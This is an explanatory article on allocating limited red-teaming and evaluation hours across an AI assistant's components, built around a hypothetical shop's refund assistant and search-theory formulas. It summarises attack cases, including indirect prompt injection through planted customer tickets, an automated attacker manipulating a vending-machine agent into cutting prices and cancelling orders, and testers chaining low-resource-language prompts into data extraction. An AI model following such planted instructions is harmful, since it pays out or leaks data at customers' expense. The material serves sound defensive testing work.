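# Allocating scarce red-teaming and evaluation effort across the components of an AI system

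## What testing effort is and what it has to cover

In red-teaming, people or programs search for failures in a system by acting as an adversary would. Evaluation measures a system's abilities or behavior against a defined test. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use both before and after they release a product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red-teaming" to the Prussian army's war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security in the 1980s, and it became common in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

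Red-teaming and evaluation both consume testing effort: expert hours, computing cost and calendar time. An AI product has many parts that can fail, and most organizations lack the resources to search all of them thoroughly, so they have to decide which parts get the effort. Even the US government's center for AI evaluation had only about $15 million in 2026, for duties that IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated would cost $84 million a year.

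Take an online shop that wants an assistant on its website to answer customers and issue refunds. The shop rents the language model from a developer and builds four components around it:

- Written instructions give the model the shop's refund policy and the cases it should hand to a person.
- A document retrieval system fetches passages from help pages, old tickets and order records and puts them in front of the model along with the customer's question.
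- A refund tool sends money when the model calls it. Its permissions fix whose orders it may touch and how much it may pay.
- An output filter checks each reply and blocks those that contain, for instance, another customer's address.

The shop has 200 hours of testing to spend before launch.

The shop can lose money even if the developer's own tests show that the model refuses nearly every request for a fraudulent refund. If the permissions allow a payment on any order number, one mistaken call can refund a stranger's purchase. If the retrieval system fetches tickets written by customers, a customer can plant an instruction in one telling the model to approve the next claim, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The filter inspects only the text of replies, so it won't catch a wrong payment. The instructions may also contradict themselves about damaged goods.

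OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker of the same name, which the company tried in July 2026 on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practicing on a simulated copy of the agent, GPT-Red got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Each harm required both a model that could be tricked and permission for the agent to take the action.

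### Failures outside the model

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations in which Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Some targets were bare models, and others were systems in which a model works with plugins, databases and other software. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore input filters, databases and cloud resources will probably miss weaknesses that an attacker could use. Testing only the model can also overstate the risk, since an attack that works on a bare model may fail against the finished product.

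In one of their cases, a product that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video conversion tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the server to send requests inside the company's own network, and might have gained access to internal resources. Questioning the model would not have revealed this weakness. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

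Another operation attacked both the model and the system around it. The testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal functions, injected text that made the system write a script to run those functions, and then executed the script to extract private user data.

These cases show that testing the model alone can miss serious failures. But one company's team chose which cases to publish, and the paper doesn't give the number of findings in models and in the parts around them, so we can't use the cases to work out what share of the 200 hours should go to those parts.

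Part of the neglect comes from testers specializing in either AI or conventional software, while real attackers exploit whichever is weaker. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional security red teams. Every AI paper had a team attacking an AI component, but none reported scanning and exploiting ordinary software. No security paper had a team attacking an AI component.

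Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are safe alone can fail together, which complicates any plan that allocates hours component by component. In the shop, serious harm requires both a planted sentence that reaches the model and a refund tool that can pay out generously. Testers should therefore test the refund tool inside the working assistant, with hostile documents in the document store.

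### Kinds of effort and what they cost

In expert red-teaming, people who know the system or the danger improvise attacks and follow up whatever looks promising. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee in the US government at about $350,000 a year. That is $175 an hour over 2,000 working hours, or $35,000 for all the hours in the shop's budget, and specialists whom AI companies also want will cost more. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Instructions also limit which harms an exercise can find. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks, and the success rate changed with how specifically the instructions named the risk.

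The expert time needed to break a model's protections varies widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker reports that breaking one model's protections took about five hours for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' heavy investment in guarding against the biological requests. Protections have also improved over time. Red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, though every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

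Automated attacks replace much of this labor with computing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about eighty years on a single chip. Testing on a smaller budget can still be informative. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would pay to break each of four leading models reliably. The estimates differed by more than a factor of 100, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than $14,000 on the two most resistant models.

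In OpenAI's copy of a public prompt-injection challenge, the automated red-teamer GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-Red for this type of attack, using as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs, and it did not report what either side's effort cost. The result also doesn't show whether a person or a machine would sooner notice an outdated video library. Automation still leaves work for experts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, surveyed 18 tools for running tests on a model. More than half use an AI model to score the answers and have no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the scores are. Microsoft's team found such scoring adequate for hate speech but less so for medicine or cybersecurity.

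A benchmark run gives the system a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. It is the easiest kind of effort to repeat and compare, and it measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. Prices for agents, which take many steps on each task, have climbed:

- One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and *EarlyEval* (2026) records a price above $2,200 for the dearest model on a related benchmark. Development can take dozens of passes.
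- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 to put one agent through eight benchmarks.
- A simulated airline service desk, the nearest thing here to the shop's assistant, costs between $0.31 and $180 per run, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

Cheap evaluations can give misleading results. In the airline test's original form, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. A single run also hides inconsistency. Hugging Face cites a case in which performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Running one well-known comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Limiting each attempt to too few tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, also distorts results. In AISI's *Evidence for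 inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the hacking tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, so the total cost depends mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

Trials with human participants measure what people can do with a system's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Half of the novices could use language models and half had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the other group. The difference was not significant, although models had been outscoring experts on biology benchmarks. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and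 occupied four people for over a year. The cost is within the range for the benchmarks themselves, for which METR gives figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Recruiting participants also takes considerable effort. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers a study of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports over 7,000 invitations, more than 2,000 registrations and 527 usable red teams. The refund assistant hardly needs a trial on this scale, but the shop could pay a few dozen people to try to get refunds they are not owed.

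Process audits examine how an organization builds and runs the system. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to look at development processes, organizational structures and incentives, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the shop, an auditor might ask who approves changes to the refund limit and who would notice an unapproved change. Few prices for process audits are published. At IFP's rate, two auditors working for two weeks would cost about $28,000, which is most of the shop's budget, so a shop this size would more likely choose a day of interviews.

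Calendar time limits all of these, and money cannot always buy more of it. According to published dates that miclchen collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers report getting days where they once got weeks, often through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running.

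### Risk, precision and recall

To compare components, testers need two estimates for each. The defect probability is the estimated chance that the component contains a serious failure nobody has discovered. The severity is the loss to expect if that failure occurs or someone exploits it. Risk is their product:

risk = defect probability × severity

A component with a 5% chance of a $1 million failure carries a risk of $50,000, and so does one with a 50% chance of a $100,000 failure. The next hour of testing may still be better spent on one than the other, because the formula for dividing a budget also has to account for how quickly testing finds an existing failure. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to estimate each asset's value and likelihood of exploitation before an engagement begins. Likelihood of exploitation differs slightly from defect probability, since a flaw can exist for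 years before anyone exploits it.

Both estimates are hard to make for AI. Severity depends on how the model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model might help with creative writing or summarize patient records, where its mistakes matter far more. The shop therefore cannot copy a severity figure from the model developer's tests. Probability is hard to estimate because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. When Microsoft's testers probed an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the pictures by hand. A wrongly set permission usually fails every time someone tries it, but an ambiguous instruction might fail in one conversation out of 200, and the testers have to decide what failure rate counts as a defect.

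Estimates of this sort produce a list of suspect components, and two numbers measure how good the list is. Suppose an organization has 100 components, 20 of them defective. Its screening method flags 25, of which 15 turn out to be defective.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of defective items that the method flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Some security papers call these efficiency and coverage. Flagging 25 components at random would give a precision of about 20%, so the method finds three times as many defects per inspection. Flagging all 100 would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 20%, and the organization did not have the resources to test them all. Recall is harder to measure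 than precision, because a defect in an unflagged component stays hidden until somebody tests that component or an incident exposes it.

### Searching, fixing and releasing

Suppose that on the second day a tester finds that a customer who reopens a closed ticket receives the same refund twice. The shop has to decide how urgently to repair this compared with the other flaws it knows about. This decision is called triage, and it depends on how likely abuse is, what it would cost and how hard the repair is. The shop also has to decide where the testers look next. The double refund doesn't settle that, because the refund tool may be full of such mistakes or the testers may have already found the only one. Whether to launch is a third decision, which depends on the residual risk, meaning the expected loss that remains after testing and repair, and on whether the shop could restrict the assistant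 later. METR similarly points out that a developer can tighten the safeguards of a model it hosts after a bad result, but that some releases don't allow this.

Organizations often split the work along these lines. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming becomes a performance unless someone tracks the findings, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes don't cause new problems.

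Testers can find a failure without being able to confirm that it has been fixed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards with six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not properly test that configuration, so it had no result of its own on whether the released safeguards held. Dividing effort between components mainly means deciding where to search for unknown failures, which testers cannot list and rank beforehand.

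## Dividing a fixed budget between components

To divide its 200 hours, the shop needs to estimate each component's defect probability, severity, and discovery rate, which is how quickly testing finds a defect if one exists.

### The marginal-return rule

Call the defect probability p, the severity L and the discovery rate a. Suppose a component does contain a defect, and each hour of testing has the same small chance a of exposing it. A tester misses the defect for one hour with probability 1 − a, and for h hours in a row with probability (1 − a)^h. When a is small this is very close to e^(−ah), so:

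chance of finding an existing defect = 1 − e^(−ah)

If a is 0.02, testers need 50 hours on average to find the defect. They have a 50% chance of finding it in the first 35 hours, but the next 35 hours add only 25 percentage points.

The component contains a defect only with probability p, and finding it saves L if the shop then fixes it. So:

expected loss averted = pL(1 − e^(−ah))

The marginal return, meaning what the next hour averts, is the slope of this curve:

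marginal return = pLa × e^(−ah)

It starts at pLa and falls as testing goes on. Suppose the next hour on the filter would avert $300, while the last hour planned for the refund tool would avert $200. Moving that hour to the filter gains about $100. The shop can keep making such moves until every component that receives hours has the same marginal return. A component receives none if even its first hour would avert less than that. Writing λ for the shared marginal return, each funded component gets

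h = (1/a) × ln(pLa/λ)

and the shop adjusts λ until the hours add up to 200.

The exponential curve comes from search theory, which the US Navy developed in World War II to find enemy submarines. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, derives it by treating a search as a series of random glances. If each glance has the same small chance g of catching the target, n glances find it with probability close to 1 − e^(−ng). Morse, who had headed the Navy's research group, reports that the formula also fits a person looking for a book on disordered shelves, scanning 100 to 200 books a minute. Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, published the results on distributing effort, which had first appeared in a confidential report.

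The Navy's problem usually had one target, so the probabilities of its possible locations added up to one, but the shop may have defects in all four components or in none. Morse covers this case too, with the example of looking for failures in complex equipment, and again the searcher searches only the most promising sites. Iida (1984) gave each hiding place its own discovery rate and reward for success, which correspond to a and L.

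The general theorem is in Lawrence Stone's 1975 book *Theory of Optimal Search*, and the US Coast Guard's search-and-rescue software relies on it. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) explains that a plan of this kind gives the best estimated chance of success at every moment of the search. If the shop followed the rule hour by hour and then had to launch early, it would have made the best use of the hours spent, judged by its own estimates. In *What's Happened in Search Theory Since the 1975 Lanchester Prize?* (1989), Stone found that much of the later research concerned moving targets. Software can also be a moving target if developers change a component while testers are working on it.

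### The shop's 200 hours

The estimates below are invented, with losses in thousands of dollars.

| Component | p | L | Risk (pL) | a | First-hour return (pLa) | Best hours | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 57 | 20.3 |
| Refund tool | 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 113 | 40.7 |
| Retrieval | 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 30 | 11.2 |
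| Instructions | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 109.2 | | | 200 | 72.2 |

At this division, one more hour on any of the three funded components would avert about $193 in losses. The first hour on the instructions would avert only $160, so they get no hours, although they are the component most likely to be defective and the quickest to test. They would get their first hour once the budget passed about 233 hours. If an hour costs $175, the rate worked out earlier from IFP's figures, the shop should stop at about 217 hours, because each hour after that would cost more than the losses it averts.

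An equal split of 50 hours each averts 59.3. Putting all 200 hours into the refund tool, the riskiest component, averts 51.9.

The refund tool accounts for more than half of the total risk, so a shop that ranks components by risk and tests the riskiest first will start there, with no obvious point at which to stop. The 200th hour of testing the refund tool would avert $81, while the first hour on the retrieval system would avert $640. Ranking by risk also leaves out how quickly testing reduces risk, so it places the retrieval system third even though that system has the highest first-hour return.

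Dividing the hours in proportion to risk does much better, averting 71.9. That is partly luck, because the riskiest components in this example are also the slowest to test. If the refund tool and the retrieval system swapped discovery rates, the best share for the refund tool would fall from 113 hours to 76, even though its risk stayed the same.

### Other discovery curves

The exponential curve assumes that testers search at random and sometimes cover the same ground twice. Morse compares this with an orderly search that covers every spot once. With just enough effort to cover the whole area, the orderly search is certain to find the target, while the random search has a 63% chance.

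Some components can be tested systematically. The refund tool has a finite list of permissions, and a tester might be able to check them all in 100 hours. If those checks reliably exposed any defect, they would avert the tool's full risk of 60. The best use of the other 100 hours would avert about 34 more, for a total of 94 instead of 72.2. Testers can't list every sentence a customer might plant in a ticket, so the exponential curve fits the retrieval system better than it fits the refund tool.

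A curve can also start flat, as it did for the AISI hacking tasks that needed the higher token limit. If testers needed 20 hours to build a set of hostile documents before they could find anything in the retrieval system, the marginal return on testing it would be zero for those 20 hours. A team that followed the rule one hour at a time would never start, so it has to compare whole plans. The plan that includes the set-up averts 68.1 in total, compared with 66.3 for the plan that leaves the retrieval system untested.

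In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) judged the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for others. He gave a method for dividing effort that works with any detection curve. The shop would still have to learn its own curves, most likely from records of when past testers found defects.

### Wrong estimates and the equal split

Moderate errors in p and L make the plan only slightly worse. Suppose the refund tool's true defect probability is half the estimate. The best division would be about 75 hours for the filter, 82 for the refund tool, 39 for retrieval and 4 for the instructions, which would avert 53.3. The shop's original plan would avert 51.9, still more than the 47.5 from an equal split. The result is the same if instead the severity is half the estimate, or if developers fix only half the defects that testers find, because these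 quantities are multiplied together.

Errors in the discovery rate a have less intuitive effects. Halving the refund tool's rate to 0.005 lowers its best share only from 113 hours to 106, because each hour finds less but the defect also takes longer to find. At 0.002 the share drops to 60 hours because most of the effort would be wasted, and at 0.04 it drops to 74 because testers would finish sooner. For a given λ, a component should get the most hours when a equals eλ/(pL), which is about 0.009 for the refund tool.

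Giving a component no hours is costly if it turns out to matter. If the contradictory instructions about damaged goods could cost the shop $40,000 instead of the estimated $4,000, the plan would still avert $72,200 in expected losses, but an equal split would avert $85,800. The equal split is better whenever the true severity is above about $21,500, more than five times the estimate. A minimum of ten hours per component reduces expected savings by about $700 if the estimates are right, but increases them by about $10,600 if the instructions are ten times as costly as the shop thought.

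Morse recommends spreading effort evenly if a searcher knows nothing about where the target is. Because returns diminish, moving an hour from one place to an identical one after an even split loses more than it gains. Hong proves that an equal split is best when all places are equally likely to hold the target and equally quick to search, and shows that it is no longer best when search rates differ. For evaluators testing an AI system, the flaws in each component would also have to be equally severe. An equal split is therefore safer when the evaluators' estimates could be off by more than the differences they think they see between components. They may be able to reduce those errors, for instance by using facts about the teams that built each component.

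Experts may also disagree. In one of Hong's examples, one estimate gives a 99% chance that the target is in the first of two locations and another gives 17%, and the 99% estimate gets three times the weight. Analysts usually average the estimates and then make a plan. Hong instead makes a plan for each estimate and averages the plans, which puts more effort into the first location than the usual method does. Hong's example places the target there, so averaging the plans gives a better chance of finding it. It would have done worse if the target had been in the second location, so the example doesn't settle which method the shop should use.

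Hong also shows that a searcher cannot construct the plan that is truly best at every moment without already knowing where the target is. This matters less in a very long search, because the true chance of success approaches 100% as long as the searcher has not ruled out the right place. The shop can't rely on this, because even its best plan leaves a residual risk of 37.0 out of 109.2.

### Components in combination

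So far, each component has caused its own separate loss. In a layered defense, an attack has to pass several components. Suppose the shop loses $200,000 only if the retrieval system lets a planted instruction through and the refund tool's permissions allow the payment. If the two defects are independent, the chance of having both is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, and the risk is 24. After h₁ hours on retrieval and h₂ on the refund tool:

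remaining risk = 24 × e^(−(0.04h₁ + 0.01h₂))

An hour on retrieval now reduces the risk four times as much as an hour on the refund tool, however many hours the shop has already spent. Repairing either layer stops the attack, so the shop should put every hour into retrieval, the layer it can test fastest. Fifty hours on retrieval would leave a risk of 3.2, compared with 14.6 if the shop spent them on the refund tool.

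This result depends on the defects being independent. Suppose both components rely on the same check of a customer's identity, and there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the check defeats both. If each component's overall defect probability stays the same, the chance that both fail rises from 12% to about 17%, and the shared flaw accounts for 60% of those double failures. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shop should test the identity check as a separate component, because repairing other defects in the retrieval system would not fix the shared flaw.

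Other systems fail if any one part fails. Suppose a defect in the filter, the refund tool or the retrieval system could expose the same customer database, with a loss of $100,000. Adding the three risks gives $130,000, which is more than the whole loss. The chance of at least one defect is 83%, so the risk is $83,000. Fixing every defect in the refund tool would lower it only to $76,000, because an attacker could probably still get in through one of the other two. If those two were already sound, the same repair would remove a risk of $30,000.

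An attacker might target whichever component has the largest remaining risk. To guard against this, the shop would equalize the remaining risks rather than the marginal returns, spending about 42 hours on the filter, 153 on the refund tool and 5 on retrieval. This lowers the largest remaining risk from 19.3 to 13.0 but raises the total from 37.0 to 42.2. Dividing the hours is harder still if attackers can guess the plan.

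Components that are sound separately can still fail together, as Sinha and colleagues pointed out. The shop can give a suspicious pair its own line in the budget. If the combination of customer tickets and the refund tool had a 20% chance of its own $200,000 defect, with a discovery rate of 0.01, it should get 46 of the 200 hours. This works only for a short list of pairs, since four components form six pairs and twenty form 190. Pairs that connect text from strangers to an action involving money are a sensible place to start.

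A single test can also cover several components. Suppose testers attack the whole assistant and find defects in the filter, the refund tool and the retrieval system, each at half the usual rate. Spending all 200 hours this way averts 79.6, compared with 72.2 from testing the components separately. The gain would shrink if one component hid another's defects, for example if the filter blocked replies that would reveal a retrieval problem.

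### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers face similar combinations. They draw fault trees, diagrams of which equipment failures together cause an accident, and then calculate how much each part matters within the whole. Three common importance measures are:

- Birnbaum importance is the chance of system failure if the part is defective, minus the chance if it is sound.
- Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk rises if the part is certainly defective.
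- Risk reduction worth is the factor by which risk falls if the part is certainly sound.

Suppose the shop loses $200,000 if the refund tool's permissions are defective and either planted text or contradictory instructions mislead the model. If the defects are independent and have the probabilities given earlier, the chance of this loss is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.2), or 26.4%.

| Component | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
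|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | 0.88 | 3.3 | unlimited |
| Instructions | 0.18 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Retrieval | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The refund tool ranks first on all three measures because no money leaves without it. The measures don't include the discovery rate, so they aren't enough to divide the hours. In the marginal-return formula, the shop can replace L with the $200,000 loss multiplied by a component's Birnbaum importance. The first hour then averts $1,440 on the instructions, $528 on the refund tool and $192 on retrieval. The instructions should therefore come first here, although they received no hours when their defect could cause only a small loss of its own.

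The order changes as the developers make repairs. Once the instructions are sound, planted text is the only remaining way to mislead the model, so the Birnbaum importance of the retrieval system rises from 0.06 to 0.30 and the first hour spent on it becomes worth $960. The shop should recalculate after each major repair. Its results will be rougher than a nuclear plant's because it has only its estimates of p, whereas plants have records of how often pumps and valves fail.

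### A risk budget for each component

An organization can also set a limit for each component instead of minimizing the total loss. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose this for AI systems already in use. They divide a system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models, and give each a maximum allowable risk. Their software would estimate the three risks from the system's behavior and intervene when one exceeded its limit, for example by switching off a source of documents.

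Banerjee and Raju warn that keeping total risk within budget does not make each component acceptable, because unused allowance in one can offset an excess in another. Suppose the shop allows a risk of 10 per component, or 40 in total. Its best plan leaves a total of 37.0, which is within budget, but the refund tool alone accounts for 19.3, which exceeds its allowance.

Bringing every component under its limit would take 246 hours and leave a total risk of 33.2. Spending those hours by the marginal-return rule would leave 29.2, so the limits cost the shop about $4,000 in expected losses. That could be worth paying if reducing one kind of loss can't make up for another kind. For instance, a shop might refuse a large risk of leaking addresses, however safe its refunds were.

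The framework is weaker at handling interactions between components. Banerjee and Raju treat the system's risk as approximately the sum of the three component risks, and include any interactions in those three numbers. They also calculate each component's share of the total, and these shares add up to 100% if doubling every component's risk rating doubles the system's risk. They describe this as a modeling assumption suited to additive or nearly additive systems. It doesn't hold for a two-layer defense, where doubling both defect probabilities quadruples the risk and each layer's share comes out at 100%. A tool with permissions, such as the shop's refund tool, also has no obvious place among datasets, hardware and models, although the framework allows for more components.

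Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. Their worked example, in which all the numbers are assumed, is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about combining two drugs, the assistant answers with unusual confidence and gives no source. CENTRY rates the dataset's risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3. CENTRY then disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can answer confidently.

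The proofs about tracing a problem to its source require that faults in different components leave distinguishable signs in the system's behavior. At the shop, a planted ticket and a contradictory instruction could cause the same wrong refund, so the payment record alone would not show which component had used up its risk budget.

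## Software testing guided by risk

The shop divided its 200 hours using invented estimates of defect probability and severity. Software testers have had to estimate these for decades, and many follow a routine called risk-based testing. Some also use statistical models that predict which files contain defects.

### From a list of risks to a test plan

Felderer, Großmann and Schieferdecker (2018), in *Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches*, sort the many versions of the routine into a taxonomy. It classifies each version by what the testers want to protect, how they assess risk, and which testing decisions the assessment then guides. One version, SmartTesting, has seven steps:

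1. List the items at risk, such as components, features or requirements.
2. Estimate the probability that each item is defective, usually from the defect records of earlier releases or related projects.
3. Estimate the impact of a defect on customers and the business.
4. Multiply probability by impact.
5. Group the items into levels, such as low, medium and high risk.
6. Decide how thoroughly to test each level. Testers might run every branch of the code at the high level and only the most common uses at the low one.
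7. Adapt the plan to each component.

Felderer and colleagues expect more failures in products that are complex, use new technology, have changed a lot, have had many defects before or have inexperienced developers.

Testers should revise the scores as results arrive. Suppose the shop's testers spend 60 hours on the refund tool and find nothing. At a discovery rate of 0.01, they had a 55% chance of missing an existing defect, so the probability of a defect falls only from 30% to 19%. Researchers have paid less attention to revising scores than to using them to plan tests. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) discusses a review of 24 approaches, of which 22 use risk estimates to guide tests and only two use tests to improve the estimates.

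They also describe a trial by Carrozza, Pietrantuono and Russo on a system for watching ports and coasts. For each component, the researchers fitted a curve to the defects found so far and estimated how many remained. They then directed further effort to the component where it would remove the most defects. With the same total effort, this method found more defects than dividing the effort equally or by component size.

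Testing standards now recommend risk-based testing. *A Taxonomy to Assess and Tailor Risk-based Testing in Recent Testing Standards* (Großmann, Felderer and colleagues, 2019) compares three of them. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 makes risk part of test planning. A guide from ETSI, a European standards body, also has testers correct their likelihood estimates after testing. OWASP, a community that works on web security, uses risk to allocate testing resources and to judge how much a finding matters to the business. Großmann and colleagues find the standards mostly abstract, often with no concrete guidance on how to carry out the steps, so a company can follow a standard and still score its risks badly.

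### What the scores hide

Many teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 instead of estimating percentages and dollars. Suppose the shop does this, and each likelihood score covers 20 percentage points, so 2 means more than 20% and up to 40%. Each impact score covers a tenfold range, so 2 means $1,000 to $10,000, 3 means $10,000 to $100,000, and 4 means $100,000 to $1 million.

| Component | Likelihood score | Impact score | Product | Risk in dollars |
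|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 3 | 3 | 9 | 30,000 |
| Refund tool | 2 | 4 | 8 | 60,000 |
| Instructions | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3,200 |
| Retrieval | 2 | 3 | 6 | 16,000 |

The refund tool and the instructions get the same combined score, although the refund tool's risk is about 19 times as large. A defect in the refund tool would cost 50 times as much as one in the instructions, but multiplying the scores counts it as only twice as bad.

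Felderer and colleagues note that qualitative values "can only be sorted and compared". The numbers 1 to 5 only indicate an order, so any other increasing numbers would represent the same judgments. If the shop labeled its impact levels 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, the products would be 60 for the refund tool, 30 for the filter, 20 for retrieval and 12 for the instructions. This would put the components in the correct order without changing the judgments about any of them.

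Grouping the scores into levels loses more information. Suppose the shop treats scores of 8 and above as high risk, gives each high-risk component 60 hours and leaves 20 hours for retrieval. This plan averts $59,900 in expected losses, about $600 more than the $59,300 averted by an equal split, while the best plan averts $72,200. The shop spends 60 hours on the instructions that they don't need and too few on retrieval, where each hour finds defects quickly.

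Felderer and colleagues recommend treating probability and impact as separate dimensions when setting levels. The PRISMA method does this with a four-quadrant matrix, in which each quadrant has its own test approach. The refund tool, which is less likely to be defective but expensive if it is, would fall in the opposite corner from the instructions. The shop could then give the instructions a quick check and have its most experienced testers search the refund tool at length.

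Rough estimates in percentages and dollars would be better still, because the shop's plan loses little when they are moderately wrong.

### Predicting defects from code

Software defects tend to cluster in a small share of files. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) cites a study of AT&T software in which 20% of the files contained 80% of the bugs. In the GNU C++ compiler, 10% of the files appeared in half of the issue reports, and half of the files never appeared in any.

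A defect predictor uses measurements of the code to guess where the clusters are. Developers take an earlier release, measure each file, and record whether anyone later traced a bug to it. They fit a statistical model to these records, and the model then gives a defect probability for each file in the next release. Common measurements include:

- size, usually in lines of code
- complexity, such as the number of independent paths through the code
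- churn, meaning how much of the code has changed recently
- past bugs in the same file

*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) adds the number of developers, their experience and who owns the code.

*Tuning for Software Analytics* (2016) reports that defect predictors often locate 70% or more of the defects, and that some trained on NASA software have also been useful elsewhere. But it warns that any method that focuses on parts of the code can cause testers to miss defects in the rest.

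The measurements are also open to doubt. In *Qualities of Quality*, Champion, Khatri and Hill (2021) examined 75 reviews of research on software quality. They found that researchers widely questioned whether common measures are valid, had not adequately evaluated machine-learning methods, and still used old datasets. "Code smells", a popular set of warning signs such as duplicated code, were only weakly related to poor quality, and some studies found them in better software.

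The shop's refund tool may also be just a few files that somebody wrote last month. The shop could borrow a predictor from another project, but it would have no record of its own to check the predictions against.

### Defects found per line inspected

A flag on a file does not indicate how long the file will take to inspect. Suppose the assistant's software has 10,000 lines, split between ten large files of 800 lines each and forty small files of 50 lines each. Nine of the large files and three of the small ones contain one defect each.

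| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Files flagged | 10 large | 10 small |
| Defective files among them | 9 | 3 |
| Precision | 90% | 30% |
| Recall | 75% | 25% |
| Lines to inspect | 8,000 | 500 |
| Defects per 1,000 lines | 1.1 | 6 |

Model A has much better precision and recall, but reviewers with time for only 2,000 lines will get through two and a half of the files it flags and find about two defects. With Model B, they will find three defects in the first 500 lines and have time to review another 1,500 lines elsewhere. Large files are more likely to contain a defect because they contain more code, so a model can score well by flagging them and still save reviewers little work.

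Effort-aware evaluation measures how many defects a reviewer would find with a limited amount of inspection. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) describes work by Kamei and colleagues, who measured the share of defects found after inspecting 20% of the lines. They used a model to rank individual code changes instead of whole files, and found in six open-source and five commercial projects that it could catch risky changes early. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) also treats prediction as a ranking task, because a model that classifies files well may rank them badly when some take far more effort to inspect than others.

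Inspection is slow. *Tuning for Software Analytics* puts each reviewer's speed at 8 to 20 lines a minute, so a team of four would need 27 to 67 person-hours to read Model A's 8,000 lines, up to a third of the shop's budget. Reviewers would spend most of that time on sound code. In the projects that *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) examined, 97% to 99% of the lines in a defective file were clean.

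Ranking files by defects per line resembles the marginal-return rule, since a shorter file has a higher discovery rate than a longer one with the same number of defects. But the ranking ignores severity, so a spelling mistake in an error message counts as much as a permission that lets the assistant refund any order. To correct for this, the shop should multiply each file's score by the loss a defect there could cause.

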